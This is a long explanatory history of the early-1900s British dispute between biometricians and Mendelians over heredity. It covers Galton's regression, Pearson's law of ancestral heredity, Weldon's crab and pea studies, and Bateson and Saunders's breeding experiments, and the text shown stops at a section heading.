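# The biometrician–Mendelian controversy over heredity, Fisher's 1918 reconciliation, and rival accounts of AI motivation

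## Heredity, variation and correlation around 1900

The biometrician–Mendelian controversy was a dispute among British researchers about heredity from about 1894 to 1918. The biometricians measured large numbers of people, animals and plants, and treated heredity as a statistical relation between one generation and the next. The Mendelians made controlled crosses and treated heredity as the transmission of discrete units, which they called factors and biologists now call genes. In a 1918 paper, Ronald Fisher showed mathematically that many factors acting together would produce the kind of statistics the biometricians had collected. *A century of variance* (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018) calls Fisher's paper the deepest and clearest account of how the two schools fit together.

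Francis Galton began the statistical study of inheritance with measurements of families. Karl Pearson, a statistician at University College London, turned Galton's methods into a mathematical discipline called biometry. W. F. R. Weldon, an Oxford biologist and Pearson's ally, measured crab and snail shells to look for evidence of natural selection. William Bateson, a Cambridge biologist, led the Mendelians and coined the word "genetics". Udny Yule, a statistician and former student of Pearson's, argued as early as 1902 that the biometricians' and Mendelians' laws were compatible. Fisher, who had studied mathematics at Cambridge, was 28 when his 1918 paper appeared.

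The main events run as follows.

- **1889:** Galton publishes *Natural Inheritance*, the book on which the biometricians build.
- **1894:** Bateson argues in print that new species arise by jumps from one stable form to another.
- **1900:** Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak bring Gregor Mendel's forgotten 1866 paper on peas back to notice.
- **1902:** Bateson answers Weldon's criticism of Mendel with a book-length defence. Yule publishes his attempt to join the two theories.
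- **1904:** Pearson works out a Mendelian model and finds that it does not match the family resemblances he has measured. The British Association meeting of that year gets a section to itself in William Provine's history of the conflict, *The Origins of Theoretical Population Genetics*.
- **1906:** Weldon dies, leaving an alternative to Mendel's theory unfinished.
- **1908:** G. H. Hardy in England and Wilhelm Weinberg in Germany independently work out what Mendelian factors do in a randomly mating population.
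- **1910:** By this year Herman Nilsson-Ehle in Sweden and Edward East in the United States have tested in plants the idea that several factors can affect one trait.
- **1918:** Fisher's paper reaches its publisher on 15 June and comes out on 1 October, according to the dates in the annotated reprint by Moran and Smith (1966).

### Darwin's theory and blending inheritance

In Darwin's theory, published in 1859, natural selection works on small differences. Radick (2023), in *Myth 18*, sets out its three conditions. Individuals vary, only some survive the struggle for existence and reproduce, and their offspring tend to inherit whatever helped them survive. If deer with slightly longer legs escape wolves a little more often, the next generation will have slightly longer legs on average, and over many generations the gains add up. Plant breeders have seen gains add up in the same way. Charlesworth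 and Edwards describe an experiment, begun in Illinois in 1896, in which breeders bred each generation of maize from the 20% of plants with the most oil in their kernels. The average oil content eventually rose more than 20 standard deviations above its starting point (the standard deviation measures how widely individuals scatter around the average).

The third condition leaves open how inheritance works. Darwin, like most of his contemporaries, supposed that the contributions of two parents blend, so that a child's hereditary make-up is halfway between theirs. If so, random mating would halve the variation in a population each generation. For example, half of a population might be 2 inches taller than average and half 2 inches shorter, entirely because of heredity. If they mate at random, a quarter of the couples have two tall partners and children at +2, a quarter have two short partners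 and children at −2, and half are mixed and have children of average height. The mean squared deviation from the average, which Fisher later named the variance, drops from 4 to 2, and then to 1 in the next generation.

In *The Nature of Inheritance*, the opening chapter of his 1930 book on natural selection, Fisher proved that blending inheritance halves the heritable variance in each generation under random mating. If x and y are the parents' heritable deviations from the average, the child's is ½(x + y), and its square is ¼(x² + 2xy + y²). Under random mating xy averages zero, while x² and y² each average the parental variance V. The children's variance is therefore ¼(V + V), or half of V. If mates resembled each other as closely as parent and child usually do, the loss would still be about a quarter per generation. With random mating, new hereditary differences would have to supply half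 the variance in every generation to keep variation steady, and less than a thousandth of the variance at any moment could be ten generations old.

The Scottish engineer Fleeming Jenkin had raised a related objection in an 1867 review of Darwin. He imagined a colonist, supposedly superior to the people of the island where he settles, whose advantage halves in his children and keeps shrinking in later generations until it disappears. Since the 1950s, writers have often said that this objection defeated Darwin's theory because Darwin lacked Mendel's account of heredity. Radick traces that story to Fisher's chapter and thinks Darwin had a fair answer. Breeders mate the best with the best, and a harsh enough struggle for existence leaves mostly good mates to choose from. Darwin credited Jenkin with a useful correction, and in the next edition of the *Origin* he removed the small role he had given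 to rare, strikingly different individuals. The arithmetic of halving still holds wherever inheritance does blend and mates are not closely matched, but Radick disputes the claim that it halted Darwinism.

### Galton's heights: regression and correlation

Galton offered prizes for family records, which gave him figures on how closely children resemble their parents. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he analysed the heights of 928 adult children of 205 couples. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The population average was 68¼ inches. On average, children deviated from it in the same direction as their mid-parents, but only two-thirds as far. When the mid-parent height was 71¼ inches, 3 inches above the population average, the children's expected average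 was 70¼ inches, or 2 inches above it.

Galton called this regression. Statisticians now use the word more widely, for the average change in one quantity that goes with a one-unit change in another. Here, the children's height changes by an average of two-thirds of an inch for each one-inch change in mid-parent height.

Reading the same table from children to parents gives a different regression, one-third. Children 3 inches above the average had mid-parents who were, on average, only 1 inch above it. Galton explained this apparent paradox by arguing that people near the average are so numerous that a very tall man is more likely to be the unusually tall son of ordinary parents than the typical son of very tall ones.

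Correlation measures each quantity in units of its own spread, so it gives the same figure whether children's heights are predicted from their mid-parents' or the reverse. Half the people in Galton's population fell within 1.7 inches of the average, so 1.7 inches can serve as the unit for children. Mid-parents vary less, because averaging two people evens out extremes, and their unit is about 1.2 inches. Mid-parents one unit (1.2 inches) above average have children who are, on average, 0.8 inches above it, or 0.47 of the children's unit. Children one unit (1.7 inches) above average have mid-parents who are, on average, 0.57 inches above it, which is also 0.47 of the mid-parents' unit. The correlation is therefore 0.47. It would be 1 if children's heights followed exactly from their mid-parents' and 0 if the two had no tendency to vary together. Galton did not present it this way in 1886,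 and Pearson, Yule and Francis Edgeworth developed the standard formulas later.

In *Natural Inheritance*, Galton halved the two-thirds to get one-third for a single parent. Individual parents and children have about the same spread in height, so this figure is also roughly the correlation between them, and it turned out to be low. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* (Bernardo, 2020) reports that Pearson's later work, which used new data as well as Galton's, put the average parent–child correlation for height at 0.51 and the correlation between brothers at 0.53. Galton also estimated progressively smaller contributions from grandparents and more distant ancestors, an idea Pearson developed into the law of ancestral heredity.

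Galton's assumption that people married without regard to height did not last. He based it on his records, in which marriages between a tall and a short partner (26 in his table, though his text gives the total as 32) were about as common as marriages between two tall or two short partners (27). Charlesworth and Edwards give the correlation between husbands' and wives' heights as 0.28, and Fisher had to allow for it in 1918.

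Galton's figures also bear on the halving problem. He asked why each generation contains the same proportion of tall people when tall people so rarely have equally tall parents. He answered that two processes balance. Averaging the parents and regression towards the mean pull the families' averages together, and then the children within each family scatter again. The numbers fit closely. Heights in the population have a spread of 1.7 inches, which squared is 2.89. Averaging the two parents halves this to 1.45, and regression multiplies that by 4/9, which leaves 0.64. Brothers and sisters scatter around their family's expected height with a spread of 1.5 inches, which squared adds 2.25 and brings the total back to 2.89.

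Under strict blending, every child of the same couple would inherit the same average, so only environment could explain that scatter. Even if it did, the heritable part of the variation would still shrink away. Galton's table could not show whether the scatter was hereditary or environmental. He described the result precisely, but for a mechanism he had little more than a comparison with pouring water into wine.

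### Mendel's cross

Mendel, a Moravian monk, had approached heredity from the other end, by crossing varieties that differed in kind. Mendel, in *Experiments on Plant Hybrids* (1866), crossed peas that had round seeds with peas that had wrinkled ones. All the hybrid seeds were round. The 253 plants that grew from them fertilised themselves and bore 7,324 seeds, of which 5,474 were round and 1,850 wrinkled, a ratio of 2.96 to 1. Mendel saw no transitional forms. (He called these seeds the first generation of the hybrids. Geneticists now count the hybrids themselves as the first generation and these seeds as the second.)

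The wrinkled seeds bred true, growing into plants that produced only wrinkled seeds. Of 565 plants grown from round seeds, 193 produced only round seeds and 372 produced both kinds, again with about three round seeds to each wrinkled one. The original 3:1 ratio was therefore a 1:2:1 ratio of true-breeding round, hybrid round and true-breeding wrinkled seeds.

In later terms, each plant carries two copies of the factor for seed shape, one from each parent. The factor has two alternative forms, or alleles, here R and r. A plant with two like copies (RR or rr) is a homozygote, and a plant with one of each (Rr) is a heterozygote. When a heterozygote makes eggs and pollen its two copies separate, so that half the eggs carry R and half carry r, and likewise the pollen. This separation is segregation. Chance then does the rest:

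| | Pollen with R | Pollen with r |
|---|---|---|
| **Egg with R** | RR, round | Rr, round |
| **Egg with r** | Rr, round | rr, wrinkled |

The four combinations are equally likely, so RR, Rr and rr occur in a 1:2:1 ratio. The seeds show a 3:1 ratio because R is completely dominant, which makes an Rr seed look like an RR seed. More generally, dominance is any departure of the heterozygote from the midpoint between the two homozygotes, and some factors show none. Fisher's 1930 chapter treats dominance as an inessential part of Mendel's scheme. The essential part is segregation, which distinguishes the scheme from blending inheritance. The r allele has no visible effect in a round Rr seed, but it can pass unchanged to the next generation.

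Mendel also followed two characters at once. Of 556 seeds from hybrids for both shape and colour, 315 were round and yellow, 101 wrinkled and yellow, 108 round and green, and 32 wrinkled and green. These counts are close to 9:3:3:1, the ratio expected if the two factors segregate independently.

### Factors in a randomly mating population

Peas normally fertilise themselves, which halves the proportion of heterozygotes each generation. Mendel calculated that after ten generations only 2 plants in 2,048 would still be hybrids. People and most animals do not self-fertilise, so they require a different calculation. *The History of the Panmictic Population Concept and Its Legacy* (Walton, Aylward and colleagues, 2025) credits Yule with bringing random mating into Mendelian theory in 1902. Yule assumed that the descendants of a cross bred freely among themselves and found that the 3:1 ratio persisted.

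In the general case, a fraction p of the copies of a factor in a population are allele A, and the remaining fraction q are allele a. Random mating amounts to drawing two copies at random for each child. The child is AA with probability p², aa with probability q², and Aa with probability 2pq, since the A can come from either parent. If p is 0.6, the children are 36% AA, 48% Aa and 16% aa. The share of A among their alleles is 36% plus half of 48%, which is 60%, as before, so the proportions stay the same in every later generation.

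Hardy wrote *Mendelian Proportions in a Mixed Population* (1908) to correct Yule's reported remark that a dominant condition such as brachydactyly (abnormally short fingers) should spread until three people in four had it. Hardy started with one pure-bred short-fingered person for every 10,000 normal people. After one generation of random mating, about 2 in 10,000 would have short fingers, and the proportion would then stay constant. It is three in four only when both alleles are equally common, as they are after a cross.

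Hardy's result assumes a large population in which all types are equally fertile. Under those conditions, inheritance does not reduce variation, so Darwin's difficulty disappears. Fisher adds in his chapter that chance alone would halve the variance in a population of n individuals in about 1.4n generations. For a population of a million, that is 1.4 million generations, compared with one generation under blending inheritance.

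### Degrees and kinds

Height is a continuous trait, meaning it varies by degrees, whereas Mendel's peas were either round or wrinkled. In 1900 it was hard to see how one theory could explain both kinds of trait, and biometricians and Mendelians each had reason to think the traits they studied were typical.

Galton and Mendel chose traits with opposite qualities. Galton chose height partly because its distribution was smooth. Mendel explains in *Experiments in Plant Hybridization* (an older English version of the pea paper) that he left out differences of a "more or less" nature because he could not separate them sharply. He also knew that hybrids are nearly always intermediate in some characters, such as the size and form of the leaves. Galton noticed that where the parents differed most in height, the children showed a faint tendency to fall into two sets, one taking after each parent.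 The tendency was too slight to show in his summary table, and he drew no conclusion from it.

Bernardo writes that many Mendelians inferred that continuous traits were not inherited because they showed no distinct classes, and that de Vries even used discontinuity as a test of whether a trait could be transmitted. A biometrician who had found a parent–child correlation of 0.51 could hardly accept this conclusion. The two sides also disagreed about evolution. Pearson and Weldon held with Darwin that selection works on small differences of degree, while Bateson thought that new species arose from variation in kind. If Bateson was right, the biometricians were measuring something of little importance to evolution.

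## The biometricians' case for heredity as a statistical relation

Pearson and Weldon thought differences of degree were important in evolution. They argued that an unusual animal affects its species only if its peculiarity spreads to many others. To find out whether it is spreading, they said, biologists have to measure how common the peculiarity is, how it affects survival and how far offspring inherit it. They made this case in the opening editorial of Biometrika (1901), a journal they founded in consultation with Galton. They meant the argument to apply whether or not variation was continuous. Their motto came from a letter in which Darwin professed no faith in "anything short of actual measurement and the Rule of Three" (the schoolroom method for proportions).

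The journal also came out of a quarrel over a Royal Society committee. Pence (2011), in *Describing our Whole Experience*, recounts that Weldon organised the committee for biometric work. Galton pressed him to admit Bateson, who filled it with allies until Pearson and Weldon resigned in 1900.

By then Pearson had defined heredity in a way that suited the programme. His 1896 instalment of *Mathematical Contributions to the Theory of Evolution* takes any measurable feature of a parent and the same feature, or another, in its offspring, and defines the strength of heredity as the correlation between the two across many pairs. He told readers to give up hope, for the time being, of a formula linking an individual parent to an individual child, because too many small causes act in any one case. He thought research should start with the population as a whole and work down to narrower classes.

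This definition does not require parents' characters to blend. Weldon recognised that the offspring of a cross may be intermediate between the parents, a patchwork of both, or like only one of them, and he thought these outcomes probably differed only in degree. Eye colours seldom blend, yet Pearson reported that they followed the law of regression in 20 to 30 kinds of family relationship.

### The law of ancestral heredity

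Galton gave the law its usual wording in 1897, in a paper on the coat colours of Basset hounds. Under this law, each parent contributes on average a quarter of a child's heritage, each grandparent a sixteenth, and so on back. In the 1898 instalment of *Mathematical Contributions to the Theory of Evolution*, Pearson worked out the correlations these weights imply.

| Ancestors | Number | Weight of each | Weight of the generation | Implied correlation between child and one such ancestor |
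|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parents | 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| Grandparents | 4 | 1/16 | 1/4 | 0.15 |
| Great-grandparents | 8 | 1/64 | 1/8 | 0.075 |

The weights of the generations (½, ¼, ⅛ and so on) add up to 1. An ancestor's correlation with a descendant measures how well we can predict the descendant's trait from that ancestor alone. The ancestor's weight is different because it measures only what that ancestor adds to the prediction when we already know all the others.

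Pearson turned Galton's "contributions" into a formula for prediction. Let k₁ be the parents' average deviation from the mean of their generation, k₂ the grandparents' average deviation, k₃ the great-grandparents', and so on. If the trait varies equally in every generation, and women's measurements are first scaled up to match men's, the child's expected deviation is

k₀ = ½k₁ + ¼k₂ + ⅛k₃ + …

Suppose a father is 4 inches above average height and a mother 2 inches, so k₁ is 3. Their parents averaged 1 inch above the mean, and all earlier ancestors were average. The expected deviation of the couple's children is then ½ × 3 + ¼ × 1, or 1¾ inches. A second couple has the same heights, but their ancestors have averaged 3 inches above the mean for many generations. Their children's expected deviation is 3 × (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …), or 3 inches, which is 1¼ inches more than for the first couple's children.

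Family records usually end after a generation or two. Tall people probably had fairly tall ancestors, so treating the missing ones as average would be a mistake, and Pearson calculated larger weights for incomplete pedigrees. When only the parents are known, the forecast is 0.6 of their average deviation. When the grandparents are known too, the weights are 0.512 for the parents and 0.293 for the grandparents. If the first couple's earlier ancestors were unknown rather than known to be average, the forecast would rise from 1.75 inches to about 1.83.

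Pearson had previously concluded that grandparents provide no further information about offspring once the parents are known. Galton's data on hounds changed his mind and made him enthusiastic about the law. He thought that, if it held, it would solve "the whole problem of heredity" to a first approximation, because the correlations between brothers (0.40), first cousins (0.075) and all other relatives follow from its weights.

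It also implied that a race would keep the gains from selection after selection stopped. This mattered to Darwinians because some biologists believed the race would return to its old average. Suppose a breeder picks parents 4 inches above average from an ordinary population. Their children average 2 inches above it. If the breeder then stops selecting and lets these children mate among themselves, the next generation averages ½ × 2 + ¼ × 4, which is again 2 inches, so the gain holds. After six generations of selection for the full 4 inches, the offspring would have over 98% of that gain and would keep it. They would also keep about 89% of the population's original standard deviation, leaving plenty of variation for further selection. This assumes that the weights stay the same while the population changes, and Pearson had no independent evidence that they would.

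Pearson doubted that one set of weights could fit every trait and species. If heredity had a fixed strength, natural selection could never alter it, which he thought improbable. His revision added an adjustable constant, the "coefficient of heredity", which equals 1 in Galton's version of the law. Lowering it to 0.9 raises the expected correlation between brothers from 0.40 to 0.44, but that between parent and child only from 0.30 to 0.31. Fertility was harder to reconcile with the law. Alice Lee, a mathematician who worked with Pearson, had analysed 6,000 male and 4,000 female cases and found a correlation between parent and child barely a tenth as large as the law required.

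### The family measurements

Pearson wanted better figures than Galton's family records provided. By 1898 he had measurements from nearly 1,100 families and hoped they would settle how far the law needed changing. He and Lee published the main results in *On the Laws of Inheritance in Man* in 1903. The data covered the stature, span (the distance between the fingertips of outstretched arms) and forearm length of more than 4,000 fathers, mothers, sons and daughters in over 1,000 families.

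Averaged over the three traits, the correlation between parent and child was nearly the same for every pairing: 0.463 for father and son, 0.462 for father and daughter, 0.452 for mother and son, and 0.460 for mother and daughter. Neither parent had the stronger influence, and the child's sex made no perceptible difference. The correlation did vary by trait. Between father and son, it was 0.51 for stature, 0.45 for span and 0.42 for the forearm. Pearson suggested investigating whether heredity might be stronger for more complex characters.

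He felt sure that such consistent numbers corresponded to "a reality in nature". But their overall average of 0.46 is about 50% higher than the 0.30 that Galton's weights imply, and the adjustment Pearson had tried in 1898 is far too small to close the gap. Part of the gap may come from assortative mating, which raises the correlation between parent and child and which his derivation had neglected. The measurements were good evidence that resemblance is strong, stable and much the same for both parents, but much weaker evidence for the fractions ½, ¼ and ⅛. Weldon had already conceded in 1902 that the constants might need modification in special cases.

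### Weldon's crabs

Correlations between relatives could show that small differences run in families, but not that they affect survival. Joshi (2017), in *Weldon's Search for a Direct Proof of Natural Selection*, notes that Darwin and his early supporters had little direct evidence of selection and argued for it indirectly. Weldon looked for direct evidence in the small shore crabs below the Marine Biological Association's laboratory at Plymouth.

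He followed frontal breadth, the width of the front of the shell. It changes as a crab grows, so Weldon and his friend Herbert Thompson compared only crabs whose shells were within a fifth of a millimetre of the same length. In 1895 the male crabs were narrower than those of 1893 in all 25 size groups, and in 1898 they were narrower again in every group Weldon had measured. Males with shells 11.9 mm long had an average frontal breadth of 791 thousandths of the shell's length in 1893, 787 in 1895 and 780 in 1898. The 1898 figure comes from only 11 crabs.

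Weldon's first report on the crabs, in 1895, drew criticism. As Pence describes the exchange, the zoologist E. Ray Lankester objected that Weldon had shown only that a certain breadth accompanies survival, and had no right to call that breadth a cause of survival. Weldon answered with Hume's definition of cause as constant conjunction. Pearson, though Weldon's ally, then argued that Weldon's allowance for growth was too crude and that even perfect data of this kind would not prove that frontal breadth affected the death rate.

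A breakwater had partly closed Plymouth Sound, and fine china clay from the rivers was settling there along with sewage from the growing towns. Weldon then tested the effect of this clay on crabs by keeping them in sea water with very fine clay suspended in it by a slow stirrer. In one trial with 248 males, 154 died and 94 lived, and the survivors had narrower fronts on average than the dead. Coarser clay killed fewer crabs and did not select among them, while mud from the beach had the same effect as the fine clay. Most of the dead crabs, unlike the survivors, had clogged gills, and Weldon believed that a narrow front helped a crab filter the water entering its gill chambers.

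He also tried the reverse, keeping crabs in hundreds of separate bottles of clean, running sea water until they had moulted and hardened a new shell. If mud was killing the broad crabs on the beach, protected crabs should turn out broader than wild ones of the same size, and they did. Weldon admitted that size is a poor guide to a crab's age and that life in a bottle might alter how a crab grows.

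Weldon's clay experiments are the best part of the case because they link a small difference to death under conditions he controlled. They do not show how much of the narrowing on the beach was hereditary, since he reported no measurements of parent crabs and their young. Silt might also have stunted the front of the shell directly.

Pearson made a similar argument from human skulls in his 1902 reply to Bateson in Biometrika. He said that Egyptian skulls from different periods, and English skulls 250 years apart, differed significantly in ordinary measurements. These measurements, rather than conspicuous oddities such as extra bones, distinguished one population from another. Pearson attributed the change to selection, although skull measurements alone cannot separate selection from changes in living conditions.

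### Weldon's examination of Mendel's peas

Weldon was not hostile to Mendel at first. Zusi's *Mendel in the Hot Seat, 1902* quotes Radick as saying that the rediscovered work was very exciting and might even have held the key to a new quantitative science of inheritance. In his 1902 Biometrika article, Weldon first compared the deviations from Mendel's seven 3:1 ratios with those that chance should produce. He found the agreement so close that a repetition of the experiments would probably fit worse, by odds of about 16 to 1. For Mendel's most complicated cross, with 639 plants in 27 classes, the odds were about 20 to 1. Weldon accepted the results but asked whether they applied to peas in general.

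Weldon started with the categories "yellow" and "green", which had seemed vague to him in other people's reports. He took the seed coats off peas of a commercial variety called Telephone and arranged 18 of them as a scale of six colours, from deep green to orange-yellow. Then he sorted a sample of 943 Telephone seeds from the firm that had introduced the variety. The greenest group had 191 seeds, the yellowest had 38, and the four groups between had 581. The other 133 were piebald, often with one half of the seed greener than the other. Another variety, Stratagem, was mostly a yellowish green. Weldon thought this was a blend of the two colours and that breeders had fixed it by selection.

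Both varieties descended from Telegraph, a hybrid first sold in 1876, which its breeder traced to a single cross-fertilised flower. Under Mendel's rule, after about 25 generations of self-fertilisation, only about one plant in 33 million should bear both round and wrinkled seeds, and no seeds should be intermediate. Weldon examined 500 Telegraph seeds and found that about half were smooth, two had well-marked wrinkles, and 256 were intermediate.

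Dominance was unreliable too. Tschermak, one of Mendel's rediscoverers, had crossed yellow-seeded with green-seeded peas and obtained 300 to 400 hybrid seeds, of which about 40 were not clearly yellow. Most of the exceptions came from certain varieties. When he fertilised the yellow pea Pois d'Auvergne with pollen from the Telephone variety, 8 of the 27 seeds had green patches.

Weldon's explanation was ancestry. Mendel had based his rule for seed colour on 58 fertilised flowers on ten plants, but wrote as if any yellow pea crossed with any green one would behave in the same way. Breeders' experience with mice suggested otherwise. An ordinary white mouse crossed with an ordinary piebald commonly has white and piebald young. When an ordinary white mouse is crossed with a piebald "dancing" mouse from Japan, the young are coloured like wild mice or are almost black. Weldon thought that anyone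 who ignored ancestry and looked only at the parents' visible characters would keep getting contradictory results.

Some parts of this critique are stronger than others. The graded seeds are a problem for anyone who treats yellow and green as two sharp classes, and the failures of dominance show that dominance is not a fixed property of a character. But dominance is separate from segregation, and Weldon's case against segregation relied mainly on the Telegraph family. Seedsmen had been selecting those peas for years, and he conceded that nobody could any longer find out whether Mendel's ratios had appeared in the first generations. Accidental crosses could also have kept the stock mixed. Weldon's own article includes one pod, from a plant grown in the open, that Tschermak attributed to such a cross.

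The main difference between the two theories is the role of ancestry. Two parents that look alike may have different offspring, either because remote ancestors influence the child directly or because the parents differ in something hidden, like the r allele in a round hybrid seed. In the second case, ancestors matter only as evidence of what the parents carry. Pearson's formula gives the same forecast in both cases. Weldon held that the theory had to include ancestry itself, and Bateson answered him with a book the same year.

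### Description without a mechanism

Pearson was not much troubled that the formula left this open, given his view of science. In *The Grammar of Science*, first published in 1892, he held that a scientific law is a kind of mental shorthand that summarizes the order of our perceptions without explaining it. Pence connects this philosophy with Pearson's statistics, in which correlation and regression reduce tangled biological data to brief formulas. Speculation about unseen hereditary particles looked to Pearson like metaphysics. In 1896 he complained that it had replaced careful collection and experiment, and he could find no sound basis for a quantitative theory in August Weismann's account of the "germ plasm", the best-known mechanism proposed at the time.

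Weldon came to statistics for a different reason, according to Pence. In a lecture published in 1906, he contrasted biology with physics and chemistry, where inconsistencies between measurements affect only a small part of the whole experience. Biologists have to report how many Englishmen in a thousand are of each height, because they cannot treat the scatter as error around a true height. Statistics lets them do so without throwing the variety away. In a race of buttercups that Weldon had discussed earlier, most flowers had five petals, a good many had more, and none had fewer. Selection could therefore raise the number of petals but could not lower it unless the race's variability changed, which an average would not show.

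Pence's contrast between Weldon and Pearson is persuasive about their motives, though it rests on a handful of Weldon's texts. In practice, the two men used the same methods. Pearson also objected when others forced lopsided data into a symmetrical curve. Weldon was once angry with Pearson for refusing to remove outliers from the crab data, the opposite of what one might expect from Pence's account.

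Pearson's approach had the advantage that a breeder or physician could use a correlation of 0.5 without knowing the mechanism of heredity that produced it. But the law left most of the variation in each generation unexplained. Among children whose ancestors all had the same recorded heights, the standard deviation would still be 89% of the population's, and the variance therefore 80%. The law explained the source of this variation no better than Galton's table did, and it could not account for the regular ratios in Mendel's crosses.

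Both men addressed the problem. Weldon was working on his own theory when he died, and in 1904 Pearson tested a Mendelian model against his family data. Pearson (1909), in *Note on the Skin-Colour of the Crosses Between Negro and White*, credited Mendel with drawing attention to segregation but insisted that it was not universal and was often incomplete where it occurred.

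## The Mendelians' case for discrete hereditary factors

Bateson was arguing for discontinuous variation six years before he read Mendel. His book *Materials for the Study of Variation* (1894) starts from the observation that species living at any one time are distinct, with few intermediates between close relatives. Their environments are less sharply divided, since temperature, moisture and depth of water mostly change gradually from place to place. Bateson expected that if such environments selected among small differences, the resulting forms would grade into each other too. They don't, so he looked for the source of the gaps in variation itself. He suggested that offspring may sometimes differ from their parents by a whole step, and that new species may begin with such steps.

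This argument is suggestive at best. Darwin had already proposed that the missing intermediates went extinct because better adapted forms on either side crowded them out. Shan's *Beyond Mendelism and Biometry* quotes Weldon's complaint, in a review for *Nature*, that Bateson had never defined "discontinuous" variation. The two men had been friends since they were students at Cambridge. Davis's *Weldon, Bateson, and the origins of genetics* (2022) calls the review positive overall but dates their public break from it. A year later they were quarrelling in *Nature* over whether garden cinerarias had arisen by the selection of small variations, as Weldon thought, or from crosses between wild species.

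Bateson then turned to breeding. Nicholas (2022), in *Pioneers of Mendelian Inheritance in Animals*, points to a lecture Bateson gave in July 1899, before he knew of Mendel's paper. Bateson advised breeders to cross a variety with its nearest relatives, take one character at a time, and count how many offspring resembled each parent and how many were intermediate. Mendel had done the same. Bateson did not object to statistics, but he thought an experiment should first separate the different kinds of case.

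### What crosses show that averages do not

Edith Saunders, a botanist at Newnham College, Cambridge, had been running such experiments with Bateson since 1897. They published their results in 1902 as a report to the Royal Society. In one set of experiments, Saunders crossed hairy campions (a common wildflower) with a smooth-leaved variety.

| Cross | Offspring | Mendelian expectation |
|---|---|---|
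| Hairy × smooth | 1,006 hairy, 0 smooth | All hairy |
| Hybrid × hybrid | 408 hairy, with 3.2 hairy plants to each smooth one | 3 to 1 |
| Hybrid × smooth | 447 hairy, 433 smooth | 1 to 1 |
| Hybrid × hairy | 41 hairy, 0 smooth | All hairy |
| Smooth offspring of hybrid × smooth, bred together | 0 hairy, 51 smooth | All smooth |
| Hairy offspring of hybrid × smooth, bred together | 110 hairy, 31 smooth | 3 to 1 |

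Hairiness is dominant and smoothness is recessive, Mendel's word for a character that disappears in the hybrid. The cross in the third row, between a hybrid and a smooth plant, tests segregation most directly. If half of the hybrid's eggs and pollen carry the allele for hairiness and half the allele for smoothness, there should be equal numbers of hairy and smooth offspring, and the numbers were very nearly equal.

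The plants in the last two rows came from the same kind of cross and so had the same kinds of ancestors. The smooth plants all had a hairy parent, yet they produced only smooth offspring. By Galton's weights, 3/16 of the heritage of those 51 offspring came from hairy ancestors. When Galton applied the law to his hounds, he treated such shares as proportions of offspring, and on that reading nine or ten of the 51 should have been hairy.

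Saunders got a similar result with thorn-apples, which have violet or white flowers and prickly or smooth fruits. She took three plants with violet flowers and prickly fruits, all descended from the same type of cross, and fertilised each with its own pollen. One produced only violet-flowered offspring, some with prickly fruits and some with smooth. Another produced only prickly-fruited offspring, some violet and some white. The third produced both colours and both kinds of fruit. A forecast based on the plants' appearance and pedigree would have been the same for all three. It might have been right about the average of many such plants, but it would not have predicted how these three differed.

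Bateson himself had expressed the older view in a 1900 lecture. He compared heredity to rainfall, where we can predict next year's total fairly well but not whether it will rain tomorrow. If we know which alleles the parents carry, however, Mendel's theory gives the proportions to expect in a particular family and, when both parents are recessive, the character of every child.

Mendel's theory also made sense of several old puzzles. Poultry breeders had never managed to make the blue-grey Andalusian fowl breed true, however carefully they chose the parents. Bateson and Saunders suggested that the blue-grey birds are heterozygotes, so segregation produces some offspring of other colours in every generation. Growers of beardless wheat kept finding bearded plants in their crops, though they never saved seed from the bearded ones. If beardedness is recessive, beardless heterozygotes will keep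 producing some bearded offspring.

The Mendelians' most striking example was alkaptonuria, a rare condition that darkens the urine. The physician Archibald Garrod had noticed that the parents were first cousins in five of the affected families, which accounted for more than a quarter of the recorded cases. Bateson and Saunders pointed out that cousins are especially likely to carry the same rare recessive allele. A correlation between parents and children would reveal little of this pattern, because nearly all the parents are healthy.

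Queen's University's *William Bateson* reproduces the theoretical part of Bateson and Saunders's report, which is more cautious than Bateson's reputation suggests. The report introduces the terms "heterozygote", "homozygote" and "allelomorph" (later shortened to "allele") and lists 26 pairs of characters that obeyed Mendel's rule or probably did. But Bateson and Saunders doubted that segregation was always perfect. They had found a few smooth thorn-apple fruits with a prickly patch, which might mean that some germ cells (eggs, sperm or pollen) were mixed. They also noted how much Mendel's individual plants varied around the 3:1 average, from 43 round seeds and 2 wrinkled on one plant to 14 round and 15 wrinkled on another. Some of Saunders's crosses between garden stocks did not fit the rule at all.

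### Bateson's answer to Weldon

Weldon's article on peas appeared while the report was in press, and Bateson answered angrily within weeks. In *Mendel's principles of heredity*, Bateson (1902) likened Mendel's discovery to a gospel and its opponents to the Pharisees, and wrote that he could safely have ignored Weldon's article if a junior author had written it. The book also included a translation of Mendel's paper so readers could compare it with Weldon's account.

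Bateson's most important reply was that Weldon had criticized the wrong part of Mendel's theory. Weldon treated dominance as one of Mendel's laws and collected exceptions to it, but Bateson and Saunders thought the essential discovery was segregation, which they called the purity of the germ cells. Exceptions to dominance therefore did not count against the theory, though allowing them also makes it harder to test, because if a hybrid can look like anything, only its offspring can show what it carries.

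Bateson also questioned some of the supposed intermediates among peas. A few varieties with green seeds bore some yellow ones, and he sowed both. None of the yellow seeds of Laxton's Alpha germinated, while almost all the green ones grew. He concluded that the yellow seeds were damaged, probably by exposure after ripening, and so were not evidence about heredity. The result did not hold for another variety, Blue Peter, whose yellow seeds grew as well as the green, although few of them were yellow all over.

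Against Weldon's argument from ancestry, Bateson and Saunders held that any plant or animal with two like alleles for a character is pure for that character, however mixed its pedigree. They added that Galton's rule could still seem to hold in a population with many heterozygotes.

The French biologist Lucien Cuénot published a good test of this in 1902. As Nicholas recounts, Cuénot first crossed grey mice with albinos and bred the grey hybrids together, which gave 198 grey and 72 albino young. He then mated grey hybrids with albinos, mated their grey young with albinos, and continued in this way for five generations. About half of each generation was grey, even though by the end the grey parents were 31/32 albino by descent. Under Galton's weights, the grey share would have been three-eighths in the first of these generations and close to a third in the last.

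Nicholas calls Cuénot's mouse results a strong refutation of Galton's law. They do refute it for coat colour in mice, but Pearson had partly anticipated the problem. Bateson acknowledged in his book that by 1900 Pearson had conceded that the law did not properly describe characters in which offspring take after one parent or the other. The results were therefore stronger evidence against Weldon's appeal to ancestry than against anything Pearson still claimed about height.

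### Darbishire's waltzing mice

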